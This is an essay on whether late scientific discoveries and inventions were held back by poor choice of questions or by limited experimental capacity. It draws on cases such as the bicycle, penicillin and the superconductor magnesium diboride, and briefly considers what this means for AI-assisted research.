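# What limits scientific discovery when the tools exist: choosing questions or running experiments

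## The question, and how to show that a discovery came late

Bernard Sadow, who worked for an American luggage company, patented a suitcase on wheels in 1972, three years after the first Moon landing. He had made it from a suitcase, a leather strap and casters from a piece of furniture, according to Hagley Museum and Library's *Unpacking the Baggage Behind America's Slow Acceptance of the Wheeled Suitcase* (2024).

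Researchers sometimes make a discovery with instruments and materials that laboratories had owned for decades, and their colleagues then wonder why nobody made it sooner. Perhaps nobody had asked the right question, in which case a better choice of experiments would have brought the discovery forward with almost no extra resources. Or perhaps people had plenty of good questions but could run only so many experiments a year. Then only more laboratories, money or time would have helped.

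### The steps of research

A piece of research goes through roughly five steps. Someone chooses a question, designs a test, runs it, interprets the result, and then gets other people to accept it. Question selection means deciding which possible questions or experiments to try, and it includes choosing the question and most of designing the test. Running the test falls under experimental capacity, which is the number of experiments or observations researchers can run per year, given their instruments, materials, staff, money, permits and waiting times. Interpretation is harder to place, but it fits better with selection because it mostly affects later discoveries by changing what people try next. Acceptance belongs to neither, and a discovery can fail at that step even if the earlier ones succeeded.

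Selection and capacity sometimes overlap, because a clever experimental design can raise capacity. For example, a design that kills every bacterium except the rare one of interest lets a single dish replace thousands of separate checks. The distinction is still natural. *Scientific discovery as a combinatorial optimisation problem* treats research as a search through an enormous space of possible experiments, only a few of which lead to an adequate answer. In this search, selection means choosing where to look, and capacity is the number of places anyone can look in a year.

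A prerequisite is a tool, material or earlier finding without which nobody could have made the discovery. The aeroplane, for example, needed an engine that gave a lot of power for its weight. The discovery lag is the time between the arrival of the last prerequisite and the discovery. Suitable engines arrived around 1880 and the Wright brothers flew in 1903, so the lag was a little over twenty years. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) puts the earliest feasible flight in the late 1880s and counts the Wrights as only slightly late. This is typical of the inventions that the writer Brian Potter has surveyed.

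An input is the binding limit if having more of it would have led to the discovery sooner, while having more of the others would have changed little. If ten astronomers with good lists of targets share one telescope, the telescope is the binding limit, and an eleventh list would help little.

Yield per experiment is the average amount of useful discovery that one experiment brings. A laboratory that tests 1,000 compounds and finds two useful ones has a yield of one in 500. If it chose the compounds better and found four useful ones, its yield would double. In the simulations of *Experiment Selection in Meta-Analytic Piecemeal Causal Discovery*, choosing experiments strategically saved considerable work compared with choosing them at random, even with simple rules of thumb. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because working scientists don't choose experiments at random. Yield also depends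 on predictive validity, which is how well a result in a test system, such as a cell or a mouse, predicts the result that matters, such as the effect in patients.

### What it takes to show that something came late

Claiming that people could have made a discovery or invention earlier is easier than showing it. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology and keeps a list of such claims, set out a standard of proof in *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”* on his blog, The Roots of Progress. By his standard, anyone who claims that an invention came late has to rule out every part, material and manufacturing process as the cause of the delay. Anyone who makes the same claim about a scientific discovery also has to rule out methods and earlier findings.

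An early device that shares only the general idea of a later one is very weak evidence that the later one could have come sooner. Some people conclude from Hero of Alexandria's aeolipile, a first-century steam engine, that ancient Rome could have used steam in industry. But Crawford cites an estimate that James Watt's engine produced 250,000 times more torque.

The opposite claim, that nobody could have done it earlier, also needs evidence. Crawford's best case is the electronic computer. Commercial and military motives were strong, and engineers had already built working machines out of magnetic relays. The ENIAC of 1945 used vacuum tubes instead, and it divided about 600 times faster than the relay-based Harvard Mark I and multiplied over 2,000 times faster. Crawford is therefore confident that the vacuum tube amplifier of 1907 was a prerequisite. He is less sure whether the computer also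 had to wait for later, more reliable tubes. Even in his best case, then, the computer could have arrived anywhere from a few years to 38 years after it became possible.

Crawford (2019) had fallen short of his own standard when he asked why a machine as simple as the bicycle came so late. The idea of a human-powered vehicle goes back at least to the early 1400s, when the Venetian engineer Giovanni Fontana described a carriage that the driver moved by pulling on a loop of rope. For about four centuries inventors kept designing four-wheeled carriages, which were presumably too large and heavy to be practical. Then in 1817 Karl von Drais, a forestry official in Baden, put two wheels in line and pushed himself along with his feet. The materials, wood with iron tyres, were ancient. The delay therefore looks like a plain failure of question selection, because everybody was trying to build a mechanical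 carriage when they should have been trying to build a mechanical horse.

After Crawford published this, a reader named Nick Szabo told him that Drais's machine reportedly had brass ball bearings, a much newer technology that might have been essential for reducing friction. If so, the bicycle had a hidden prerequisite, and the fact that its materials were available in ancient times doesn't show that it was invented late.

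But the detail is probably wrong. Drais's biographer Hans-Erhard Lessing lists "hubs with brass bushings and oiling points" in Cycling UK's *The First Bicycle* (2017). A bushing is a plain sleeve in which the axle turns, and it is far older than the ball bearing. Princeton University's *A Brief History of Human Powered Transportation* also describes plain bearings on these machines. So Drais's two-wheeler may have been possible long before 1817.

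The lag is long for the wooden two-wheeler but short for a bicycle that people would want to ride. John Starley's chain-driven model came in 1885 and John Dunlop's air-filled tyres in 1888. Crawford thinks the tyres were crucial and that light, precise chains and gears probably were too. His evidence on the tyres is indirect but rather good. Riders put up with the dangerous penny-farthing, whose huge front wheel absorbed the bumps, and Dunlop's tyres took away its last advantage. Anyone who quotes a single figure for the lag therefore has to say which machine they mean.

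Crawford later became more sceptical of the whole genre. In The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* he gives another example of a hidden prerequisite. Flags are simple and the military need was obvious, but navies did not use flag-based messaging systems until the late 1700s because nobody could make out the flags at a distance until ships carried telescopes. The delay should therefore be counted from then, which makes it much shorter than it seems. He also argues that some delay is normal, because people have to get the idea, find money and time, and work through failures. A gap of several decades in the eighteenth or nineteenth century does not surprise him. The bicycle no longer surprises him either, and he can't immediately think of any gap that his model fails to explain.

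A commenter objected that a model that can attribute any delay to social context is not really falsifiable. This seems right to me for this question. Market size, research effort and communication may together explain every lag on the list, and we still would not know which one was the binding limit.

### Twice as many experiments, or different ones

It is in one way easier to judge whether a scientific discovery came late than whether an invention did, because an experiment only has to work in a laboratory, not sell. Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, proposed three conditions for calling a discovery late. Scientists at an earlier date must have had the methods to make it, been able to understand it, and been able to see why it mattered.

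Their example is sex in bacteria. In 1946 Joshua Lederberg, then a medical student, and the biochemist Edward Tatum showed that *E. coli* can combine genes from two parents. Lederberg arrived in Tatum's laboratory in March, and they had the result early in May. Zuckerman and Lederberg argue that the experiment was technically feasible thirty-eight years earlier, by 1908, when a researcher named Browning used drug resistance as a marker to select bacteria.

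The date is somewhat doubtful, and one of the two people vouching for it is Lederberg, who made the discovery. Browning worked on a different organism and got a negative result. Lederberg's design marked strains by their nutritional needs, and Tatum and George Beadle had shown the power of such mutants only in 1941, in a mould. If that work was a prerequisite, the lag was five years. However, microbiologists at Delft already knew early in the century how to mark strains by nutrition and fermentation.

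Whichever date is used, one can ask whether people would have found the result sooner by running twice as many experiments of the kind they were already doing, or by aiming the same number at a different question. The binding limit was capacity in the first case and selection in the second.

In bacteria, discovery was fairly clearly limited by the choice of questions rather than the number of experiments. Since 1875, bacteriologists had classed bacteria as "fission fungi", which reproduce only by splitting. After Robert Koch introduced his pure-culture method in 1881, they attributed most reports of variation to contamination. More experiments would have produced more pure cultures, and a pure culture of one strain cannot reveal a cross between two.

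Redirected experiments could have succeeded, but success was not certain. With the techniques of 1946, only five per cent of *E. coli* strains show recombination. A researcher who picked one strain at random would have had a 95 per cent chance of failing, and would have needed to test fourteen strains for a slightly better than even chance of success (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51).

To make the test more exact, suppose that a field runs *N* experiments a year, that a share *s* of them address the right question, and that each of those succeeds with probability *p*. The expected wait is then about 1/(*N* × *s* × *p*) years. If *s* is zero, doubling *N* changes nothing. But if *N* is 1,000 and *p* is 0.05, moving one experiment in a hundred to the right question cuts the wait to two years. Suppose instead that half of the 1,000 experiments address the right question and each of those has one chance in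 10,000 of succeeding. The wait is then twenty years. Redirecting the other half shortens it to ten years, while running ten times as many experiments, with half still on the right question, shortens it to two.

The two inputs affect each other. Tatum could take on a long shot because his laboratory had other projects under way and this one needed little time or money, so spare capacity can widen the choice of questions. That is why the test specifies experiments of the kind people were then doing. Extra capacity often goes to more of the same. Vasan, Morselli Gysi and Barabási (2023), in *The clinical trials puzzle*, examined records of 356,403 clinical trials and found that over 96% focused on previously tested drug targets. Some of that repetition may be sensible, since a better drug can succeed on an old target, but doubling the number of trials would not by itself bring in many new targets.

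A third possible answer is that somebody got the result and nobody took it up. Gregor Mendel worked out in 1865 that traits are inherited through discrete units, but his discovery was overlooked for thirty-five years, a delay that neither more experiments nor better questions would have prevented.

Wheeled luggage was also invented earlier than the usual story suggests. Hagley Museum and Library traces patents for wheeled trunks back to the first half of the nineteenth century. More patents for wheeled bags and luggage carts followed in the twentieth, but manufacturers made and sold few of them. According to Time's *40 Years and Rolling*, every department store Sadow approached in New York in 1970 turned him down. One therefore has to look for an earlier report of the same result before blaming a delay on selection or capacity.

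### Why the answer matters for forecasts about AI

AI increases the capacity for cognitive work, the part of research that needs only information and reasoning, faster than it increases laboratory capacity. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman describes two systems for biomedical research, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse. Both did in hours the reading, hypothesis refinement and data interpretation that would typically take a team weeks or months, but neither makes cells grow faster.

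If poor selection usually holds discovery back, systems like these could speed up science a great deal with existing laboratories. If capacity is the usual limit, they will mostly lengthen the queue of experiments waiting to be run. Economists express the difference as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input, such as cognitive work, makes up for a lack of another, such as experiments. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits output.

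Even if science lacks good questions, AI might not be able to supply them. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that current AI excels at prediction within existing frameworks but is poorly set up to replace them. For example, it suggests that a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted them perfectly and never found radio. This is an untested conjecture, but it illustrates how selecting questions involves two different tasks, choosing well among familiar ones and raising one that nobody has asked.

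The balance also varies by field. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, describes the laboratory in pure mathematics as a whiteboard and a laptop, and thought a tenfold acceleration plausible there. A clinical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, no matter how quickly researchers design it.

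## How long inventions and discoveries waited once they were possible

Most famous inventions appeared within a few decades of becoming possible, and nearly all of those that took more than a century were made before 1900. The evidence on scientific discoveries is less direct because it mostly measures the time since a new instrument appeared, which is not quite the same as the time since the discovery became possible.

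### Ideas behind their time

In 2010, the economist Alex Tabarrok described ideas that people could have had much earlier as "behind their time". People already spoke of ideas ahead of their time, such as Charles Babbage's mechanical computer, and of ideas that were "in the air", such as the telephone. Tabarrok's examples on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, were experimental economics, randomised clinical trials and view morphing, the technique behind the "bullet time" effect in films.

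In a randomised trial, a doctor divides patients by lot, treats one group and compares it with the other. In a passage reprinted in Innovations for Poverty Action's *RCTs* (2010), Tabarrok imagines Aristotle or one of his students recommending this, and thinks it would have changed the world. The only equipment needed is something like a coin, but working out whether chance alone could explain a difference between the groups takes probability theory, which mathematicians began to develop in the 1650s. The first well-known modern trial, of streptomycin against tuberculosis, came in 1948. The lag was therefore nearly three hundred years, or about twenty if doctors also needed the statistical methods that Ronald Fisher published in 1925.

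A few striking examples can't show how common such late ideas are. To find out, someone has to go through a long list of inventions that weren't chosen for being late.

### Potter's survey of 190 inventions

In 2026, Brian Potter had a language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, judge how early each of 190 inventions could have come. The model had to imagine a team with five years to build the invention, using what existed at the time and no new science. For each invention, Potter asked for the earliest date at which success was plausible and the earliest at which it would have been straightforward.

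He dated 166 inventions. Of these, 64% arrived within fifty years of the plausible date and 90% within fifty years of the straightforward one. Thirty had gaps of more than a century, and all but one of those date from before 1900. Medical inventions were the slowest. Before an invention became possible, missing technology held it back more often than missing science did.

Tabarrok returned to the subject in May 2026 and found the result reassuring, since most useful technologies seem to arrive fairly quickly once they are possible. He picks out the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete as the longest delayed exceptions, followed by canning and the Jacquard loom, which used punched cards to weave patterns.

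Anaesthesia seems to have been delayed because people failed to try it. In 1800, Humphry Davy suggested in a book about nitrous oxide that surgeons might use the gas in operations. Surgeons widely adopted anaesthesia only after 1846, when the dentist William Morton demonstrated ether in Boston. In the meantime, people inhaled both substances for fun. A test would have required only a supply of gas and one willing patient, so a shortage of experimental capacity probably doesn't explain the 46-year delay.

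The stethoscope is a less clear case. René Laennec's first one, in 1816, was a rolled-up sheaf of paper, and a Roman physician could have made something similar. But hearing a crackle in someone's chest is only useful if you know what it means. Laennec found out by comparing the sounds he heard in living patients with what he saw when he dissected the dead, which he could do because Paris hospitals gave him many patients and many corpses. Potter counted an invention as possible once a team could have made a working version, even if nobody would have had a use for it, so some of his gaps are probably too long.

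The model was presumably trained on the history of each invention, including the real date, so its estimates may drift towards that date and make the gaps too short. It may also miss a prerequisite that only a specialist would know about, such as the telescopes that naval flag signals depended on, which would make the gaps too long. Potter put the full prompt and output for each invention online, so specialists can check the dates in their own subject. Until some of them do, the percentages are best treated as rough.

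The list also ends around 1970, which may partly explain the finding that long gaps nearly disappeared after 1900. Suppose 100 inventions became possible in 1900, and inventors made half of them within ten years but will take two hundred years to make the rest. A list drawn up in 1970 would include only the fifty made within ten years. Any survey of existing inventions has this problem, because it leaves out those that nobody has made yet.

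Potter's imagined team helps show whether selection or capacity was the limit. The team already knows what to build, which people at the time may not have known. Five years of one team's work is also a modest effort for a whole society, even a fairly poor one. So if one team could have made an invention a century before it appeared, a general shortage of capacity is unlikely to explain the delay. Either nobody thought of it, or the people who did could not find backers or buyers, as happened with wheeled luggage.

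### Discoveries and the tools behind them

Potter's thought experiment is hard to apply to scientific discoveries because, unlike inventions, which people set out to build, discoveries may be things nobody was looking for. You cannot ask how soon a team could have found X-rays if the team has to know about X-rays to start.

In *Predictable serendipity* (2026), Alexander Krauss, of the Spanish National Research Council and the London School of Economics, examines over 750 major discoveries, including every one that won a Nobel prize, and argues that new tools triggered them. An improved microscope revealed cells, a discharge tube revealed X-rays, and a new spectrograph revealed the first planet around a Sun-like star. Accounts of about one discovery in six mention a serendipitous moment, but Krauss finds that even these discoveries came shortly after the tool that made them possible, and that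 other researchers with the same tool could have made them too.

Krauss (2026), in *The Engine of Scientific Discovery*, puts the average time from a new tool to a major discovery at 30 years in the 1800s, 21 in the first half of the 1900s, 10 in the second half and 6 since then. According to a summary of his work by AcademicJobs, a recruitment site for universities, 51% of discoveries since 1975 came within four years of the tool. Together with the ten-year average for the late twentieth century, this suggests that most discoveries follow quickly and a minority take much longer, although the two figures cover different periods.

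Research on astronomy supports the same conclusion. According to *Big and Small* (2010), the astronomer Martin Harwit found that discoveries in his field usually come within five years of becoming technically possible. *Instruments on large optical telescopes* (2016) covers ordinary research output as well as breakthroughs, and finds that an instrument without major upgrades produces the most papers five to eight years after it enters service. Two suggested reasons for the later decline are that users run out of easy projects and that rival observatories install better instruments. If the first reason is right, astronomers are quite good at seeing what a new instrument can do, and they next need another instrument.

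Astronomy may be an unusually favourable case, however. Anyone who points a telescope at the sky in a new range of wavelengths has a fair chance of seeing something new, and observing time is scarce enough that people compete to think of good uses for it. Even so, *The exploration of the unknown* (2009) warns that discoveries also depend on observers who don't dismiss odd results as instrument faults, and on referees who will give telescope time to people who can't say what they expect to find.

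*Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) compares Nobel-winning discoveries by whether the observation or the concept came first. When scientists observed a new phenomenon before they understood it, the median time to a correct concept was one year. When they had the concept first, the median time to an observation was 38 years. There are exceptions, such as superconductivity, which physicists observed in 1911 and took 46 years to explain. Still, the comparison suggests that among successful discoveries, observing usually takes longer than thinking.

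We can't yet conclude that capacity is the usual limit. Much of the 38 years may have been spent waiting for an instrument that did not yet exist, and that time doesn't count towards the discovery lag. The sample also leaves out observations that somebody made, failed to appreciate and threw away, which are the cases where poor thinking would have done the most damage.

### Whether a necessary tool is also enough

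Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, finds that every major discovery required sophisticated methods or instruments, and he calls their use a "necessary condition for discovery in contemporary science". His definition is broad and includes statistical methods, which he finds in 62% of all discoveries.

If Krauss is right, nobody makes a discovery before the tool for it exists, but it doesn't follow that somebody makes it soon afterwards. To show that, one would have to start from the tools and count the years in which laboratories owned each one but missed the discoveries it made possible. Krauss starts from the discoveries, so his sample contains no cases in which the tool existed and no discovery followed, just as Potter's contains no inventions that nobody has made yet.

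The short gaps also partly reflect how Krauss (2026) counts. *Discovery tools* classes a discovery as relying on a new tool if the tool was recent and the discoverers were the first to apply it to that problem. But being the first to apply a tool to a problem is itself a choice of question. If forty laboratories own a centrifuge and only one thinks of spinning something the others have ignored, its idea explains why it made the discovery and the others didn't, even though it needed the centrifuge.

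According to the same AcademicJobs summary, 28% of the Nobel discoveries were themselves tools, and in another 25% the discoverers built the tool and then used it. The gap in these cases is likely to be short almost by definition. An average for only the remaining 47%, in which scientists used a tool somebody else had made, would be a better measure of how long good uses go unnoticed.

A faster supply of new tools could also explain the fall from 30 years to 6. When scientists produce tools faster, a larger share of the tools in use is recent, so discoveries will tend to come from recent tools even if people are no quicker than before at seeing what each tool is good for.

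The tools themselves may also have come late. Krauss lists the ten methods that led to the most Nobel discoveries and estimates what each cost to develop. Six cost under $1,000 in 2025 prices, counting only the first prototype of the particle accelerator. That prototype cost Ernest Lawrence about $25 in 1929, or $467 in 2025 prices. Archer Martin and Richard Synge developed partition chromatography, which separates the substances in a mixture, with water, filter paper and a solvent. Fisher needed little more than a cheap calculator to develop modern statistics.

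When a tool costs little, lack of money is a poor explanation for when it was invented, but even a cheap tool may need ingredients that only recently became available. PCR, the method that copies a small sample of DNA millions of times, cost Kary Mullis at most a few hundred dollars in the 1980s. Biochemists had isolated the kind of enzyme it needs in the 1950s, but short pieces of made-to-order DNA became easy to get only around 1980. So PCR was probably not very late, and there is a stronger case that chromatography and statistics were.

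Krauss and Tabarrok both use randomised controlled trials as an example, but to make different points. Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, traces over 350 fields to the methods that started them, and credits the trials with starting experimental economics. Tabarrok says both the trials and the field could have come much sooner. They can both be right, because the field may have had to wait for a method that only needed somebody to think of it. In that case the tool was missing, but the underlying cause of the delay was poor question selection.

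### When several people find the same thing

Another way to estimate how much people overlook is to study multiple discovery, in which two or more people find the same thing independently. If three people reach a result within a year of each other, it seems unlikely that the result had been easy to find for a century. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases of multiple discovery in 1922. The sociologist Robert Merton later studied 264, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three.

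Multiple discovery also fits Krauss's account. *Creativity leading to discoveries in particle physics and relativity* describes how researchers rush to exploit a new technology and produce a cluster of redundant findings. One more person with good ideas adds little to such a field, because somebody else is about to have the same ideas.

Suppose that the chance of somebody making a given discovery in a given year, *h*, has been steady since the last prerequisite arrived. The average wait for the first discovery is then about 1/*h* years, and so is the average gap between the first discovery and a second, independent one. A gap of one year therefore suggests that the first discovery also came only about a year after it became possible. But *h* could instead have stayed close to zero for decades and then jumped because the subject came into fashion, in which case a short gap would follow a long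 wait.

A discovery can be possible for decades before several people make it at about the same time. This seems to have happened with heredity. Mendel needed only a monastery garden to find its laws in 1865, and Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak all published on them in 1900. If we knew only about those three, we would think the discovery was made as soon as it was possible.

The usual reading works better for natural selection, where the coincidence suggests a hidden prerequisite. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace reached the idea within about twenty years of each other, and their papers on it were presented together in 1858. Both had read Charles Lyell's geology, published in the early 1830s, which gave the Earth a long enough past for slow change to add up. Counted from Lyell, the lag was only a few years for Darwin, who had the idea by the end of the 1830s. It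 seems like millennia because breeders had been selecting animals for that long, and the idea is so simple that Thomas Huxley called himself stupid for not having thought of it.

Scientists can also make many of the same discoveries independently and still miss many others. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, showed how this could happen in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), using the example of 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, about 368 apples are chosen by one person, 184 by two, 61 by three and 368 by nobody.

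Price could choose the size of the tree to suit Merton's figures, so the fair test of his model is the ratio of triple to double discoveries. The model predicts one triple for every three doubles, or 0.33, which is fairly close to the 0.28 in Merton's list (51 triples and 179 doubles). Taken at face value, the lower ratio means an average of about 0.85 hands per apple, which leaves a little over 40% of the apples untouched.

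Real scientists don't search blindly, as the model assumes. They talk to each other, some discoveries are much easier to see than others, and one that everyone misses this year may be made next year. We can't use the model to estimate how many discoveries people are overlooking now, but it shows that hundreds of cases of people independently making the same discovery don't prove that the number is small.

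### Discoveries that nobody else was near

The opposite kind of evidence would be a discovery that only one person was close to making. Claude Shannon's information theory is a common candidate. He published it in 1948, and the nearest earlier work, by Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, dates from the 1920s and lacks his main theorems. Telephone companies had good reason to want the theory, and working it out required no experiments. If it was late, it was because nobody had posed the problem in the right way.

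The MIT Press Reader's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* gives a possible reason why such discoveries happen. Established scientists know which questions and methods their field accepts, so they stay close to what they already know, while outsiders are more likely to explore elsewhere. If so, choosing questions would be a particular weakness of experts, and giving them more equipment wouldn't fix it.

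However, proving that nobody else was close to a discovery is very hard, because once someone publishes, the others stop and we never learn how near they were. Merton thought that many discoveries that seem to be one person's work would have been made by others too if the first publication had not stopped them. The quick welcome for Shannon's theory might support him, since it suggests that Shannon's colleagues were nearly ready for it. The clearest evidence that nobody else was close comes from cases where someone reports a result, everyone ignores it, and decades pass before anyone gets further.

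Penicillin is partly one of these cases. Ernest Duchesne, a French medical student, described in 1897 how a mould could protect animals against bacteria, but hardly anyone noticed. In 1928, Alexander Fleming saw a different mould killing bacteria on a dish. Mouldy dishes were common in laboratories during those 31 years, but bacteriologists threw them away, so running more experiments would mostly have produced more discarded dishes.

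Fleming's discovery then waited about another decade, this time because he could not purify penicillin and largely moved on to other work. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took it up at Oxford in the late 1930s with a team that included chemists. By 1941 they had enough to start treating a policeman with a severe infection. He improved for several days while the team recovered penicillin from his urine to use again, but the supply ran out and he died. By then the team knew what to do next but did not have enough penicillin to do it.

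## Magnesium diboride: a superconductor that stood on laboratory shelves for decades

Magnesium diboride, a black powder of magnesium and boron, was never scarce, unlike penicillin. Chemists had known of it since the early 1950s, and some laboratories kept it for "various mundane purposes", according to Scientific American's *Low-Temperature Superconductivity Is Warming Up*. In 2001 a Japanese group found that it was a superconductor, and the best of its kind by a wide margin.

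A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance when it is colder than its critical temperature. Physicists give this temperature in kelvins (K), counted from absolute zero at −273 °C. Mercury, the first known superconductor, has a critical temperature of about 4 K. A higher critical temperature makes cooling cheaper. The niobium alloys in hospital scanners need liquid helium, whereas a material that works at 30 K needs only a fairly inexpensive electric refrigerator.

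Jun Akimitsu, of Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, announced the discovery at a symposium in Sendai on 10 January 2001. Physics Today's *New Conventional Superconductor Found with a Surprisingly High Tc* (2001) reports that he had been rumoured to be presenting a room-temperature superconductor, and that he described his 39 K material somewhat apologetically. But the record for comparable metallic compounds had been about 23 K since the early 1970s, and the new material cost less than $2 a gram.

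### What the test required

Physicists test a compound for superconductivity by cooling it and checking whether its resistance drops to zero or it starts to expel a magnetic field. The magnetic test works even on loose powder. The main equipment is a supply of liquid hydrogen or helium, which physicists had before they had magnesium diboride. In Berlin in the 1930s, Walther Meissner found several superconducting compounds of metals with boron, carbon and nitrogen, and John Hulm and Bernd Matthias found more in Chicago two decades later.

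The last prerequisite was therefore the compound itself, so the lag before discovery was almost fifty years. Canfield and Crabtree (2003), in *Magnesium Diboride*, put the lag at a little over forty years, because by about 1960 physicists also had a working theory of superconductivity and were searching hard for new superconductors of this type.

Swift and White cooled magnesium diboride through the temperature at which it becomes superconducting. In 1957 they published a table of its heat capacity, the energy needed to warm it by one degree, down through 40 K. A material's heat capacity jumps when it becomes superconducting, so the table could have contained the discovery. Canfield and Crabtree describe the data as sparse and the transition as "barely missed", and *Crystal Chemistry at High Pressure* (2023) also reports that the measurements did not capture the jump. Readers of the table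 therefore seem not to have overlooked any visible sign of superconductivity.

Heat capacity is a poor way to detect superconductivity in magnesium diboride. The jump at the transition is smaller than the standard theory predicts because some of the electrons take part only weakly. When Junod, Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement after Akimitsu's announcement, in *Specific heat of the 38-K superconductor MgB2*, they took about 8,000 readings with a calorimeter whose scatter is typically 0.01%. Even then, at the lowest temperatures, the milligram of grease holding the sample had up to a fifth of the sample's heat capacity. A crude magnetic test would not have needed such precision. Swift and White had the powder and could cool it enough to run one, but they had no reason to.

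### Why nobody looked

Matthias, the most successful searcher for superconductors of his time, worked from rules of thumb. As physicists usually summarise them, the rules were to look for cubic crystals with many electrons free to take part, which in practice meant compounds of transition metals such as niobium, and to avoid oxygen, magnetism, insulators and theorists. Magnesium diboride has hexagonal crystals and no transition metal. Matthias and Hulm had also found no superconductivity in the transition-metal diborides they tested, according to Physics World's *New metallic superconductor makes an immediate impact* (2001), and by their rules magnesium diboride was even less likely to superconduct.

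The rules were not foolish. Between 1950 and 1980 the number of known superconducting compounds of this type grew enormously, and the 23 K record holder, a compound of niobium and germanium, fits them well. After 1957 they also had some support from the theory of John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer, in which vibrations of the atoms pull electrons into pairs. In its simplest form the theory gives the critical temperature as

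*T* ≈ 1.13 × *Θ* × exp(−1/(*D* × *V*))

where *Θ* is the typical frequency of the vibrations, expressed as a temperature, *D* is the density of electron states available for pairing, and *V* is the strength of the attraction between electrons. Light atoms vibrate faster and raise *Θ*, while transition metals tend to have a high *D*. Nobody could easily predict *V*, so searchers mostly concentrated on the other two.

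But the critical temperature depends strongly on *V*. Suppose that *Θ* is 800 K, roughly what Junod and colleagues measured for one of their samples of magnesium diboride. If *D* × *V* is 0.2, the formula gives a critical temperature of 6 K, and if it is 0.3, the formula gives 32 K. Magnesium diboride has a low *D*, so anyone who ranked compounds by *D* would have put it near the bottom. Its high critical temperature comes from an unusually strong attraction, which is caused by one particular vibration of the boron atoms.

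The way Matthias made his samples may also have hidden the compound's superconductivity. He melted the ingredients together in an arc furnace, and the physicist Zachary Fisk suggested to Physics Today that the magnesium would have boiled away long before the boron melted. Ted Geballe of Stanford thought the magnesium would have turned into an insulating oxide. Both were guessing decades later, though Canfield and Crabtree also count the difficulty of making the compound among the reasons for the delay. That difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because heating boron in magnesium vapour at about 900 °C for a couple of hours produces magnesium diboride, and physicists could also have asked a chemist for some.

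Another common explanation, that researchers left for a more exciting subject, is surely true but covers only the last fifteen years of the delay. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered superconductivity in copper oxides, a class of ceramics, some of which were soon found to superconduct above 90 K. *A Brief Review of Recent Superconductivity Research at NIST* reports that the best known of them was so easy to make that high-school students produced it for science fairs. Peter Weiss, reporting on Akimitsu's result for Science News, wrote that the ceramics had diverted attention from conventional compounds.

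Canfield and Crabtree date the loss of interest to the 1970s, when the record transition temperature stuck at 23 K and some theorists declared that it could go no higher. Others put the ceiling at 30 or 40 K, well above the record. Researchers therefore spent roughly the first twenty years searching eagerly among the wrong materials, and fewer of them searched during the next twenty-five.

The choice of questions was what limited the discovery of superconductivity in magnesium diboride. Running twice as many experiments of the same kind would have meant testing twice as many transition-metal compounds. Physicists more or less did this between 1950 and 1980, and it did not lead them to magnesium diboride.

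Akimitsu discovered that magnesium diboride superconducts partly by following the rules. His team was studying mixtures of magnesium and boron with a transition metal such as titanium, which was supposed to supply the useful electrons. The results improved as they reduced the share of the transition metal, and the best sample had none. Physics World reports instead that the team was "apparently" trying to improve the copper oxides and was not looking for new superconductors. The titanium account is more likely, since both Physics Today and Canfield and Crabtree give it.

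Something similar happened with iron. Hosono, Tanabe and colleagues (2015) recall in *Exploration of new superconductors and functional materials* that researchers had avoided iron because they believed that magnetism destroys superconductivity. Chemists had described two layered iron compounds in about 1995. Hideo Hosono's group, which had been looking for magnetic semiconductors, found in 2006 that one of these compounds was a superconductor. In 2008 the group reported that the other became superconducting at 26 K when they replaced some of its oxygen with fluorine. Other groups soon reached 55 K with related compounds.

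### The weeks after the announcement

Many of the people who heard Akimitsu in Sendai rushed home to check his result. Paul Canfield's group at Iowa State University released the first preprint on 31 January, three weeks after the talk. They explained how to make pure samples and showed that a lighter form of boron raised the critical temperature by 1 K, which was strong evidence that vibrations of the boron atoms were responsible for the superconductivity. Physics World counted almost 50 preprints in less than two months. Many of the first measurements used powder straight from the bottle.

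So laboratories had plenty of experimental capacity in 2001. This is weaker evidence about 1960 because, according to Physics World, the quick progress owed much to a dozen years of investment in copper oxides. But most of those 50 preprints went well beyond the question of whether magnesium diboride superconducts. Testing that in 1960 would have taken one sample and perhaps a day, and groups all over the world were then testing other compounds for superconductivity.

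### One bottle among thousands

In 1960, magnesium diboride was one of thousands of compounds on laboratory shelves, and the best available rules gave no reason to test it over the others. We learn very little from the case if it shows only that someone who already knew the answer could have found it quickly.

Suppose, using made-up but reasonable numbers, that there were 5,000 known compounds nobody had tested, and that exactly one of them would have broken the record. A physicist who tested one at random would have had a 0.02% chance of finding it, and one who tested a hundred would have had a 2% chance, so nobody could be blamed for not trying. But a laboratory that tested one sample every working day would get through about 250 a year and finish the list in 20 years. Ten laboratories would finish in two years and, on average, find the record breaker after one.

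The figure of 5,000 is about right for compounds of two elements. Ninety elements form 4,005 pairs, and although many pairs form no compound, others form several. There are 117,480 combinations of three elements, and testing only one compound of each would take the same ten laboratories 47 years. A complete screen was therefore practical for two-element compounds like magnesium diboride, but not for compounds of three or more elements like the copper oxides.

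The rate of 250 a year applies only if the samples already exist. Hosono and colleagues describe a programme that also had to develop new materials. Between 2010 and 2014, over 40 researchers in four groups examined more than 1,000 materials, which is also about 250 a year, but for the whole programme. At that pace, 5,000 compounds would take some 800 researcher-years. About 3% of the materials were superconductors, even though experts had chosen every one, and none reached the project's target of 77 K.

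The programme also published a list of about 700 materials that had failed, which its members describe as new in their field. Without such lists, a physicist in 1960 who wanted to screen the untested compounds could not have found out which ones they were.

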